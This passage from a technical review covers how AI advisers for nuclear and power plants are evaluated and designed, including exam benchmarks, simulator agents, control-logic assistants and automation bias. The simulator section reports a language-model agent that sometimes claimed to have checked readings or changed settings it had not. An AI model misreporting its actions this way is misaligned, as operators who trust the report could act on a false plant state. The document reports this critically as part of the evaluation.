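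### The reactor-operator exam

The clearest published test with independent answers uses the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC wrote for people seeking a reactor operator's licence. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. Candidates needed 80 per cent to pass, and scores were not rounded up. The NRC held the last sitting in 2021 and closed the programme in 2022.

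Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave a language model all 14 exam papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021. Seven were for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors, the two American reactor types. Three questions had been deleted from the public copies, which left 697.

The model was Gemma 4, which anyone can download and which has 31 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers tested it as downloaded and after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material. For this they used 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written a step-by-step explanation for each, working from the correct answer. They also tested both versions with retrieval from seven volumes of handbooks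 that the NRC recommends to candidates. These are the results with the handbooks cut into passages of fixed length:

| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| Retrieval only | 62.27% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuning only | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

The NRC took most of its exam questions from the same banks, so the model could have gained marks by memorising them. To prevent this, the researchers removed every training question whose text matched an exam question. Some near-copies remained, but memorising them doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers also left out 93 exam questions that resembled training questions, accuracy hardly changed, at 79.80 per cent, and the number of passes rose to nine.

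The researchers also tried splitting the handbooks at section headings. This worked better than splitting them at fixed lengths for the original model but worse for the fine-tuned one, which then passed only five papers. A plant that chose its search settings before fine-tuning could end up with the wrong ones, which is a good reason to test the complete system rather than its parts.

The model's pooled accuracy of 79.77 per cent is just below the pass mark, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 76.6 to 82.6 per cent, so the test result is not precise enough to tell whether the model's true accuracy is above or below the mark. Its record of eight passes in 14 looks much worse, and Hwang and colleagues say that nobody would call a human candidate with that record reliably qualified.

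Yet the two results are consistent. A candidate with an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass a 50-question paper only about 58 per cent of the time, or roughly 8 times in 14. To pass 19 papers out of 20, the candidate would need about an 87 per cent chance on each question. A candidate whose average just meets a standard will therefore often fall below it on individual papers.

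Counting correct answers and counting passed papers can also rank reactor types in opposite order. The best set-up answered 80.23 per cent of the pressurised-water questions correctly but passed only three of the seven papers. On boiling-water questions it scored slightly lower, at 79.31 per cent, but passed five papers. Two scores of 88 per cent raised the pressurised-water average but did not change the result on the four failed papers. A score of 68 per cent on the 2015 boiling-water paper lowered the average for that type but counted as only one failure.

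The results on that 2015 paper point to a risk of fine-tuning. The original model did nearly as well on it as on other papers on boiling-water reactors, but the best fine-tuned set-up scored 11.3 points below its own average. The researchers suspect that the training questions neglected some of the paper's topics. They warn that an adviser with such a gap would sound just as confident, which is plausible, but they did not measure confidence.

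Diagrams were another weakness. The best set-up correctly answered 68.38 per cent of the 136 questions with a figure, compared with 82.53 per cent of the others. The original model without retrieval scored 71.32 per cent on the same figure questions. The small decline could be chance, given so few questions, but the fine-tuning that greatly improved the overall score brought no visible benefit here. Operators depend on piping diagrams and graphs, so a plant should report results on such questions separately.

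The exam also leaves out much of what an operator has to know, including a site's own rules, its technical specifications (the formal limits on how the plant may run) and its emergency procedures. To get a licence, human candidates also have to pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test, neither of which the model took.

Even for the subjects it covers, the exam provides none of the five measures in the earlier table. A wrong answer loses one mark whether the mistake would be trivial or disastrous in a plant, and a right answer earns the mark even if the reasoning is faulty. The researchers put each question to a given set-up only once, in its original wording. They counted refusals as errors, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer when it should. The exam also offers four answers, one of which is always right, while operators responding to a control-room alarm have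 no such list.

### Larger commercial models

For the exam, Hwang and colleagues chose a model that runs on a single workstation with no network connection, because many utilities can't send plant documents to an outside company. The result therefore does not show what the strongest models can do. Leading commercial models may well pass all 14 papers. Published tests of those models, which use different questions, suggest that a model that passed would still need a good deal of checking.

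One of these tests comes from EPRI, the research institute that helped to develop NIVA, and covers the whole power sector. According to the American Public Power Association, EPRI ran each model, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times in every phase of the test. Leading models got about 83 to 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, according to EPRI (2026). Accuracy dropped by about 27 percentage points when models had to write their own answers, and the top models scored only about 46 to 71 per cent on expert-level questions. Web search added 2 to 4 per cent, but sometimes brought in irrelevant or misleading material.

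GPT-5 scored highest on the difficult open questions, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*. Newer models have since replaced the ones named and probably score higher. The drop in scores from multiple-choice to open questions is likely to stay relevant for longer, because it shows how much a list of possible answers can help. A plant that wants to know how an adviser will respond to an operator's question should test it without such a list.

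Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, tested whether somewhat newer models could cite the right rule. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.0 access to a safety standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and asked 220 questions about it. An answer earned one point for citing the exact clause and half a point for getting only the broader requirement right. The models' average scores ranged from 0.46 for GPT-5.2 to 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

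Those are poor scores for a feature that readers rely on to check everything else. But the test can't fairly rank the models, because they used different search components and one of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the questions and reference answers. The study's other measure used software to compare the meaning of each answer with the reference. That is a risky way to score plant advice, since "open the drain valve" and "close the drain valve" are similar sentences with opposite effects.

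Accuracy also depends on the type of question. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) is a set of about 1,240 nuclear engineering questions with true-or-false, numerical or written answers. Models generally did well on facts and considerably worse on calculations and concepts. Language models helped write some of the questions and evaluate the responses, so the set is less independent than the NRC's exam. The results give some support to leaving calculations to ordinary software, as the Greek grid assistant does.

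### Simulators and test rigs

A simulator can test whether the advice or action works as the plant changes, which a written exam can't. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has run several such studies on an IAEA training simulator of a small pressurised water reactor that produces 45 megawatts of electricity. The simulator models the basic principles of a plant and is much simpler than a full control room.

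The first of these studies, *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025), gave an agent documents, control functions and a program that predicts plant behaviour. One experiment tested whether the agent could deal with an abnormal concentration of boron in the cooling water. Boron absorbs neutrons, so its concentration affects the reactor's power. The other experiment tested whether the agent could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual.

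Cha (2026), one of the same researchers, reports in the slides *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* that the agent handled 96.67 per cent of the abnormal situations and succeeded every time at creating procedures. The slides don't give the number of attempts or mention independent scoring. A rate of 96.67 per cent would fit 29 successes out of 30, which would be encouraging for a prototype but would provide little evidence about rare failures.

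A success rate can hide false reports of completed steps. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes a related experiment in which a person and a language-model system each heated up the simulated reactor ten times. The system was 7.15 per cent faster, and its times varied less. But when it worked through a written procedure in a separate test, it sometimes reported that it had checked a reading or changed a setting when it had not. It did the work once someone repeated the instruction.

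If an agent reports opening a valve that nobody has touched, an operator who believes the report will think the valve is open. Testers must therefore score what happened in the simulator, not what the agent said it did. The KAERI researchers acknowledged that their software couldn't monitor every variable, which made it hard to tell whether the system had carried out every step correctly.

The largest of the Korean experiments compared two designs on a longer task. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a procedure of 26 steps and 66 actions for shutting the reactor down and restarting it. In one design, a single agent did everything. In the other, one agent planned, another approved or rejected the plans, and a third carried them out. The researchers ran each design 100 times and logged the results with their own software.

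The single agent had a completion rate of 66.12 per cent and the group of three had 78.46 per cent. The paper defines this rate as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, but 100 runs can only give a whole-number percentage. The researchers may have averaged the share of the procedure completed in each run. That would be a much more lenient measure, because an agent that completed 66 per cent of the procedure in every run would score 66 per cent without ever finishing a restart.

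The failures clustered in the second half of the procedure, as the reactor restarted and gained power. The single agent and the group also failed in different ways. The single agent tended to lose track of limits it had looked up earlier. In the group, the approving agent caught faulty plans before they reached the simulator, but it sometimes rejected one plan after another until the run stalled. In a real plant, a stalled restart usually costs money, while a forgotten limit could cause an accident. The completion rate counts both equally as failures, and Cha and colleagues don't report how many actions would have been dangerous.

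One study, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used real equipment. The researchers built a rig at Texas A&M University with three connected loops of circulating fluid, electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel and a dummy control rod. They connected the rig to GPT-4o, which received the current readings and a computer model's forecast of conditions at a higher power. They then asked GPT-4o to analyse the present state, predict what would happen if power rose, and point out any risks.

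They published one complete exchange and judged it a success. The answer repeated the correct limits, 200°C for the heaters and 80°C for the loops, and advised a gradual change. But it also described the idle rig's temperatures as "lower than expected" and suggested that heat was not passing properly between two loops. Nothing was wrong with the rig; GPT-4o had compared readings taken with the power off to a forecast for when it was on.

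In a scored test, that would count as a false diagnosis. The researchers also credit GPT-4o with recommending steps of 5 per cent with 30-second pauses, but the published answer does not contain that recommendation. They say it flagged impossible readings they fed it, such as negative flows, but they don't say how many they tried or how many it missed. Nobody outside the team scored the answers. The study shows that engineers can connect a language model to live instruments, but it gives no usable estimate of how often the advice is right.

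The NRC exam has the most independent scoring of the tests described here, because the regulator set the answers and the pass mark years earlier for another purpose, but it is also the least like operating a plant. The simulator and rig studies are closer to the real job, but their designers judged the results themselves. A plant would need a simulator test with answers and scoring from people who did not help build the adviser.

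### Reliability over longer tasks

The trouble in the second half of the Korean restart procedure fits a general pattern of AI systems becoming less reliable as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

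Sixteen hours is two shifts in a control room, but a system working at its 50 per cent horizon fails every other task. METR also estimates the horizon for 80 per cent success, which is shorter. To get a feel for the difference, suppose that a model with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours is equally likely to fail at any moment during a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/16. These figures follow from that assumption and are not METR's measurements:

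| Success rate needed | Longest task | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | |
| 80% | 5 hours | |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | The column's operator responding to an alarm |
| 99% | 14 minutes | The column's automatic trip |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | The best result in the SIL 2 band |

Even an 80 per cent success rate means failing 1 time in 5, which is twice the failure rate assumed for the operator and 20 times that of the trip. That is too high for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level.

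The calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on how long a task takes, so a short enough task almost never goes wrong. The operator exam contradicts this. Each question was a short task, and even the best version of that smaller model got one in five wrong, perhaps often because it didn't know the answer. Spacing out the questions or splitting the exam into smaller pieces would not have helped. The bottom rows therefore don't show that a model could match the trip if its task took only a few minutes.

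## Building an adviser whose errors can be seen and contained

An adviser will give some wrong answers even to short questions, so its designers have to limit where errors can get in and make the rest easy to spot. Two gas-fired power plants now use an assistant from the turbine maker GE Vernova to investigate alarms and shutdowns. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe how the company designed it and why they abandoned two earlier versions.

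When a gas turbine trips, an engineer has to find out why. The turbine's controller runs a large network of small calculations, called function blocks, every few tens of milliseconds. Each block reads some signals, combines them and writes a result that other blocks read. The engineer traces possible causes backwards, block by block, from the signal that triggered the trip. This can take hours, even for a senior engineer. No two plants have identical logic, so a language model can't learn the answer from general training.

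### Finding the authoritative source

The first prototype read drawings of the control logic, which engineers usually exchange as a PDF. The PDF for one turbine controller ran to 6,979 pages. The team gave each page to a vision language model, which takes images as well as text, and had it list the blocks, signals and connections.

Over the whole document, only 51 per cent of the connections that the model listed matched the real logic, and only 36 per cent of the equations were exactly right, although the results from single pages had looked plausible. A trial on 100 pages had put the share of correct equations at 75 per cent, about twice the figure for the whole document. About two-thirds of the pages weren't diagrams, but the model listed items from them anyway. It also missed connections that ran from one page to the next, and it sometimes left the "not" out of an equation, which reverses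 a condition for tripping the turbine.

The team then learned from controls engineers that the program used to write the logic could export it as a table. Ordinary software turned the table's 168,220 rows into a usable map of the logic in under ten seconds. GE Vernova makes that program too, but the team hadn't known about the export because engineers didn't normally exchange the logic in that form. Fu and Gabriel conclude that developers should find out where a document came from before choosing a model to read it. For the column, that would mean taking the trip setting from the protection system's own configuration, not from a scan of the manual.

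Some older plants may have only drawings. PRO-AID, the diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory, now has a module in which a vision language model reads piping and instrument diagrams and writes the file listing a system's components, sensors and connections. Fu and Gabriel accept this use where no structured source exists. An engineer should still check every connection, because later stages may not. The later stages of GE Vernova's prototype didn't, and the mistakes carried through to every answer.

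Even the right source goes out of date. GE Vernova's assistant keeps each version of the logic separate, and the plant rebuilds the map from a new export after a change. If someone changes the logic on Friday and exports it on Monday, the assistant's answers over the weekend will accurately describe logic that the plant no longer uses. The screen should at least show the date of the export.

### Tracing one question through the graph

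The map is a graph in which each signal and each block is a point, and arrows show which signals a block reads and which it writes. The graph for one plant with seven controllers has 221,406 points.

One published example concerns a signal named L86CBPS_F_A. It indicates that a compressor bleed valve, which releases air from the turbine's compressor, isn't where the controller commanded it to be. The user asked which signals and conditions produce it. The assistant handles such a question in four steps:

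1. It chooses one of eight types of query, here a trace backwards from a signal. Fixed rules recognise common phrases such as "what drives". If the rules don't match, a language model picks a type or marks the question as unsupported.
2. Fixed software looks up the exact signal name in the graph.
3. Fixed software follows the arrows back. In this case, two blocks only copy the signal, and a third, RUNG_29, calculates it.
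4. The language model explains what the software found. It can't alter the graph that the user sees next to the explanation.

RUNG_29 turns the fault signal on when (A or D) and (not B) and C is true. A means the valve's measured and commanded positions disagree. B and C come from the signals L14HS and L14HT. D is the block's own output fed back as an input, so the fault signal stays on after the valve recovers, until B becomes true or C becomes false.

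The assistant's answer got this equation right but described some signals further upstream, including one called TNK14HS2_SEL, as "tank level and pressure indicators". They are almost certainly turbine speeds. In *Bleed Valve*, a discussion on an engineers' forum, someone with a similar turbine looked up TNK14HS1 and TNK14HS2 and found settings of 95 and 93 per cent, which determine when a speed relay closes and opens the bleed valves. The answer also called L14HT a "high-temperature condition", although names beginning with L14H normally refer to speed on these controllers.

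Fu and Gabriel print the answer without mentioning the error. A turbine engineer would probably notice it, but a new colleague might go looking for a tank. The trace was correct, and the language model introduced the error when it expanded an abbreviation. The export includes descriptions of many connections, so software with fixed rules could print the plant's own description beside each name, much as the Greek grid assistant inserts its numbers directly.

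### Fixed plans or an agent

The second prototype used the same graph, but an agent decided which searches to run and when to stop. Fu and Gabriel compared it with the present design on 40 questions, asked three times each, using the same language model for both.

| | Agent | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
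| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average text processed per question, in tokens (word fragments) | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap between items found on repeated runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

Fixed plans cut token use to a twentieth and the median response time to a third. The agent made between 0 and 31 searches per question, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up. A crew would have no evidence to check such an answer against.

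The figures for speed and repeatability are convincing, though a system could find the same wrong items every time. The correctness scores are weaker evidence. Software generated the questions from eight templates, all about one alarm, and language models wrote the reference answers and marked the results. Each score is an average of marks from 0 to 100, so 94 per cent doesn't mean that 6 answers in 100 were wrong, and it doesn't show whether any error was dangerous. Fu and Gabriel say the score is useful for comparing designs but isn't a validated estimate of accuracy in the field.

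Fixed plans also limit the user to questions that the designers foresaw. Fu and Gabriel would still use an agent where nobody can list the valid steps in advance. The questions that matter after a high-level alarm on the column are few enough to list, so an agent would mainly add uncertainty.

Other designers give the language model more to do. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a design for diagnosing industrial faults, the model picks from a registered list a method for smoothing each sensor's data, and fixed software sets the parameters, but a language model also proposes the diagnosis. On the Texas A&M test rig, Lim and colleagues had the model both plan the analysis and carry it out through software tools. Either design could handle a wider range of problems than GE Vernova's, but a mistake by the model could change the finding as well as its wording.

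Fixed software should check whether readings are within their limits. Athe, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to warn operators when a reactor reading left its permitted range. The model seemed to give the same alarm whatever the variable or its value, and it mostly gave the wrong limits when asked for them. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the training material was only a few pages long, so a current system should do much better. Even so, one line of ordinary code can compare a reading of 400°C with a limit of 389°C correctly every time.

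### Making errors visible

GE Vernova's design guarantees that the same query on the same signal in the same version of the graph will return the same evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of the answer, or the choice of query when the language model makes it. If an engineer asks what a signal affects and the model instead chooses a query for what affects the signal, the software will retrieve accurate evidence for the wrong question. The screen should therefore begin with the query in plain words, such as "Conditions that can cause L86CBPS_F_A", so the engineer can catch the mistake before reading on.

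The software also limits each search to ten arrows back, which is about five blocks, and to 150 points. The assistant records when a limit has cut a search short, and the screen has to make this obvious, because operators could otherwise mistake an incomplete list of possible causes for a complete one.

Some researchers look for evidence inside the model. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, fine-tuned a small model on reactor documents and found the six neurons, or internal computing units, in its final processing layer that had changed most. Switching off all six lowered the model's score from 0.150 to 0.139 on a measure of how closely its wording matched reference answers. The fall was statistically significant, but the score doesn't measure factual accuracy, as Lee acknowledges. A method like this may eventually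 help developers test a model, but a crew can't yet use it to decide whether to believe an answer and needs evidence it can check against the plant.

### Refusing to answer

GE Vernova's assistant can stop at three points. It declines a question that fits none of its eight query types. If the signal or block isn't in the graph, it reports that it found nothing. If a name has several matches, it prompts the user to choose one. This matters because one block name, RUNG_1, appears in more than 150 places in a single controller.

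All 40 test questions fitted one of the eight types, so the comparison with the agent doesn't show how often the assistant correctly refuses questions it can't answer. A buyer should test that separately, using questions that resemble the eight types but fall outside them. For example, "Can I restart the column?" uses familiar words but can't be answered from a map of the control logic. The refusal should also direct the operator to the right procedure, because the operator will still have an alarm to deal with.

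### Keeping the assistant inside the plant and off the controls

The language model, the graph and the rest of the software run on one server at each plant, because site rules don't allow plant data to leave. This also means the plant doesn't depend on an internet connection during an emergency. The model has to be smaller than one a cloud service could offer, but the design makes this easier to manage because the model doesn't plan the searches and so has less text to process.

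The isolation has another drawback. Site rules prevent the plants from sending usage data to a central service, so Fu and Gabriel can't report whether the assistant has shortened investigations or how often engineers find mistakes in its answers. If engineers at one plant discover an error, those at the other will hear about it only if somebody reports it.

The assistant has read-only access to the plant's alarm server and its historian, the database of past measurements. It can't send commands to the control system. Staff can verify this on a test system by trying to change a harmless setting from the assistant's account and confirming that the control system rejects the change. They should repeat the check after every upgrade.

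### A correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation

PRO-AID gives the language model even less responsibility for the finding than GE Vernova's assistant does. The software, which Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) describe in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, contains equations for how a healthy plant behaves. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the heat one stream loses should equal the heat the other gains. PRO-AID puts the sensor readings into each equation and calculates the difference between the two sides, called the residual. If a residual is too large to be noise, at least one of the sensors or components in that equation is faulty. Each fault produces large residuals in a particular set of equations, so the pattern of residuals can identify it.

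The researchers tried this on a molten sodium loop at Argonne. Operators added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor, and about a minute later five residuals moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 then received the diagnosis and the supporting data and named the right sensor.

The other answers in the paper show that a fluent explanation can misstate a correct diagnosis or support it badly. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 listed faults 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Fault 6 was the diagnosis, which leaves fault 5 unaccounted for. Fault 5 may not exist, or GPT-4 may have left it out, and an operator reading the answer couldn't tell which.

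The researchers also asked about a healthy sensor. GPT-4 wrote that its readings were "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluded that it was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but an operator who followed the reasoning could have distrusted a working sensor. In this case GPT-4 was making a diagnosis from the sensor's statistics, rather than explaining one already made.

Argonne claimed in a press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, that constraining the model's output "acts to eliminate hallucinations". Dave and colleagues warn more cautiously that designers must constrain the model to keep it from spreading inaccurate information. Their evidence is one deliberate fault and a few sample answers, with no count of errors in the explanations.

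If PRO-AID diagnosed that the column's level sensor was reading low, the true level would be higher than the display showed. If the language model shortened this to "the level is low", the operator might add more liquid, which could be dangerous. To prevent this, fixed software should print the diagnosis in a standard sentence at the top of the screen, with the language model's explanation below it. Tests with real crews are needed to find out whether operators would notice a conflict between the two.

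### What retrieval could not have fixed at Texas City

GE Vernova's researchers tried their system on a real trip from October 2025. The trace showed that a badly positioned bleed valve could have caused it. A separate tool checked the recorded measurements, which showed that the command to the valve had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel take this as confirmation that the valve didn't move. That is the most likely explanation, but a position sensor stuck at 97 would have left the same record, and they don't report another measurement that would rule out a stuck sensor.

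At BP's Texas City refinery, everyone who relied on the level instrument was misled. The distillation tower was 170 feet tall, but its level instrument covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. These are figures for the day of the accident from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, in CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007):

| Time on 23 March 2005 | Instrument reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
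|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The vapour cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m. One high-level alarm had sounded during the night, when the crew first filled the bottom of the tower. A second alarm, with its own switch slightly higher up, should have sounded but didn't.

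An adviser with every manual in the refinery could have cited the correct limits accurately and still have wrongly reported that the level was falling, because it relied on the instrument's reading. Better search couldn't have corrected that reading, but it might have given the crew reason to doubt it. Staff had reported faults in the level indicator before the start-up, and the valve for sending liquid from the tower to storage was closed, although the procedure required the crew to send liquid there.

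The flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the problem. The crew pumped in liquid for more than three hours without removing any, but the control-room display didn't make the imbalance clear. Between 11:16 and 11:50, the level rose by 31 feet, or roughly 28,000 gallons at about 900 gallons per foot, while the instrument showed it falling. Some of that rise may have come from liquid expanding as it heated, but nothing in the flows could explain a falling level. The CSB also blamed cost-cutting, poor training and fatigue, which a better display would not have fixed.

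### A mass balance for the column

A mass balance compares what enters a vessel with what leaves, and any excess must still be inside. In an invented example, suppose the bottom of the column holds 2,000 kg of liquid when the level reads 100 per cent, so each percentage point is 20 kg. In normal running, 1,000 kg of feed enters each minute, 600 kg leaves from the top as vapour, and 400 kg drains from the bottom.

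Now suppose that the level sensor sticks at 50 per cent and the feed rises to 1,100 kg a minute. The controller receives an unchanged level reading, so it leaves the drain valve where it is. The high-level alarm uses the same sensor and stays silent. If the other flows don't change, liquid builds up at:

1,100 − 600 − 400 = 100 kg a minute, or 5 percentage points a minute

After two minutes, the calculated level is 60 per cent and the instrument still reads 50. The bottom section will be full after ten minutes, so software that raised an alarm at a 10-point difference would leave the operator eight minutes to act.

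That difference alone doesn't identify the faulty instrument, because the fault could be in any of the flow meters. PRO-AID can narrow it down by comparing several checks. A weight check compares the level with the pressure at the bottom of the column, which rises as liquid accumulates. A valve check compares the position of the drain valve with the flow through it.

| Fault | Mass balance | Weight check | Valve check |
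|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor stuck | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Drain flow meter wrong | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Feed or vapour meter wrong, or a leak | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pressure gauge wrong | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Drain valve blocked | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The third row covers several possible faults, and the adviser should list all of them instead of picking the most likely one. If the level sensor is in doubt, the adviser should report the conflict first and recommend nothing that depends on the level reading. It can still show the operator the procedure for running without a reliable level reading.

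Mass balances can also miss an overfill. If the flow meters are out by a combined 20 kg a minute, the calculated level drifts by 1 point a minute, or 60 points in an hour, so the software has to compare changes over short periods, perhaps ten minutes. But an overfill of only 20 kg a minute would then look like ordinary meter error, even though it would fill a half-full bottom section in 50 minutes. The weight check, or a second level sensor that works on a different principle, would have to catch it.

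A failed data link could defeat all three checks at once. If every reading froze at its normal value, the flows would balance and the level would look steady, whatever was happening in the column. So the software also has to confirm that each reading is recent and came from the instrument itself.

These checks should run continuously and raise their own alarm, because a crew that believes the level reading has no reason to ask an adviser about it. Fixed software can do this without a language model. The model could then explain which readings conflict and find the suspect sensor's maintenance history.

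## Testing the operator and the adviser together

Whether an adviser makes the plant safer depends on how operators respond to it as well as on its accuracy. They may follow wrong advice, reject correct advice, or spend so long deciding that the column fills before they act. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always correct. An adviser that is right 90 times in 100 could therefore be safer than one that is right 95 times, if operators usually notice the first one's mistakes and rarely notice the second's.

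Operators usually read the adviser's advice before they have reached a judgement of their own, and it affects which instruments they look at next. Their errors are therefore not independent of the adviser's, just as an alarm and a trip that share a sensor can fail together. Multiplying the two error rates, as if the operator were an independent check, would underestimate how often both are wrong at once.

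### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission), or to miss a problem the recommendation omits despite evidence of that problem (an error of omission).

Suppose a blocked drain valve is causing the column to overfill. The adviser wrongly blames the level sensor and recommends leaving the feed on. An operator who leaves it on, even though the panel shows that the drain flow has dropped, makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that the adviser lists three possible causes but leaves out the blocked valve. An operator who checks all three, finds nothing wrong and stops looking makes an error of omission.

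Even a careful operator would follow wrong advice if all the instruments agreed with it, so following it is not always a sign of bias. A test of automation bias therefore has to leave some contrary evidence where the crew can find it. It also needs crews working without the adviser for comparison, because people discount evidence even when no computer is advising them, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe.

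### Bainbridge's ironies

The underlying problem is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in process plants where designers had automated normal operation and left operators to handle whatever went wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate.

The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operators have no good way to check those decisions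 as they happen.

Taking over is even harder. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. The skill fades without use, so after years of watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out. The column's operator has perhaps ten minutes, and the automatic controller may have hidden the early signs by opening the drain valve wider and wider to hold the level steady.

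An operator with an AI adviser still works the valves, so the skill most at risk is diagnosis. Bainbridge warned that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking problems through. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills that their operators had learned under manual control and that later generations would not have.

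That concern applies to Ahmed Wafi's hope of using AI to keep some of what retiring operators know. A searchable record could preserve the facts, but Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. New plants may give operators fewer chances to do that. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new reactors may take few manual actions during routine operation and will mostly monitor, diagnose and manage exceptions.

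Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, and it doesn't estimate how fast operators lose their skills. A trial in an adviser's first month would miss this loss, because the operators would have learned to diagnose faults without the adviser.

### Does more automation make its failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the more work automation does for people, the worse they should perform after it fails. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In it, more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what the system was doing. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues summarise and defend the meta-analysis in *Absence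 of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*; three of the four had worked on the original.

The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by how automated they were and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means people always did better with more automation, and −1 means they always did worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
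|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The scores show the direction of the effect and how consistent it was, but not its size, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34 per cent worse. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five showed a loss with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed an improvement.

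Six experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to choose an action. For the column, the first kind would report that "the level reading disagrees with the flows", and the second would also advise the crew to "cut the feed". The decline after a breakdown was much more consistent in this group of experiments, at −0.90. This suggests that an adviser should stop at the diagnosis and leave the choice of action to the crew. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so a plant should test both designs before relying on this result.

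A more basic difficulty in applying these results to an AI adviser is that the analysts' averages don't show how often people follow a wrong diagnosis. "Broke down" in the table means the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The analysts treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined it with other measures, such as questionnaires.

The people in the experiments were also mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. One of those four, which tested airline pilots, found that more automation improved routine performance. Two found no effect, and the fourth found that performance got worse.

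### The nuclear simulator studies

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined four nuclear simulator studies to see whether the lumberjack effect appeared in realistic work. One study, from 1998, made them doubt that anyone can rank real work by its degree of automation. When they tried to calculate how automated each of six scenarios was, they could justify almost any ranking by changing which activities they counted.

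In a 2009 study at the Halden project's laboratory in Norway, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The operators weren't used to automation that controlled a whole plant, so they seemed likely to lose track of what it was doing. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews for signs of this and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected problem had not occurred.

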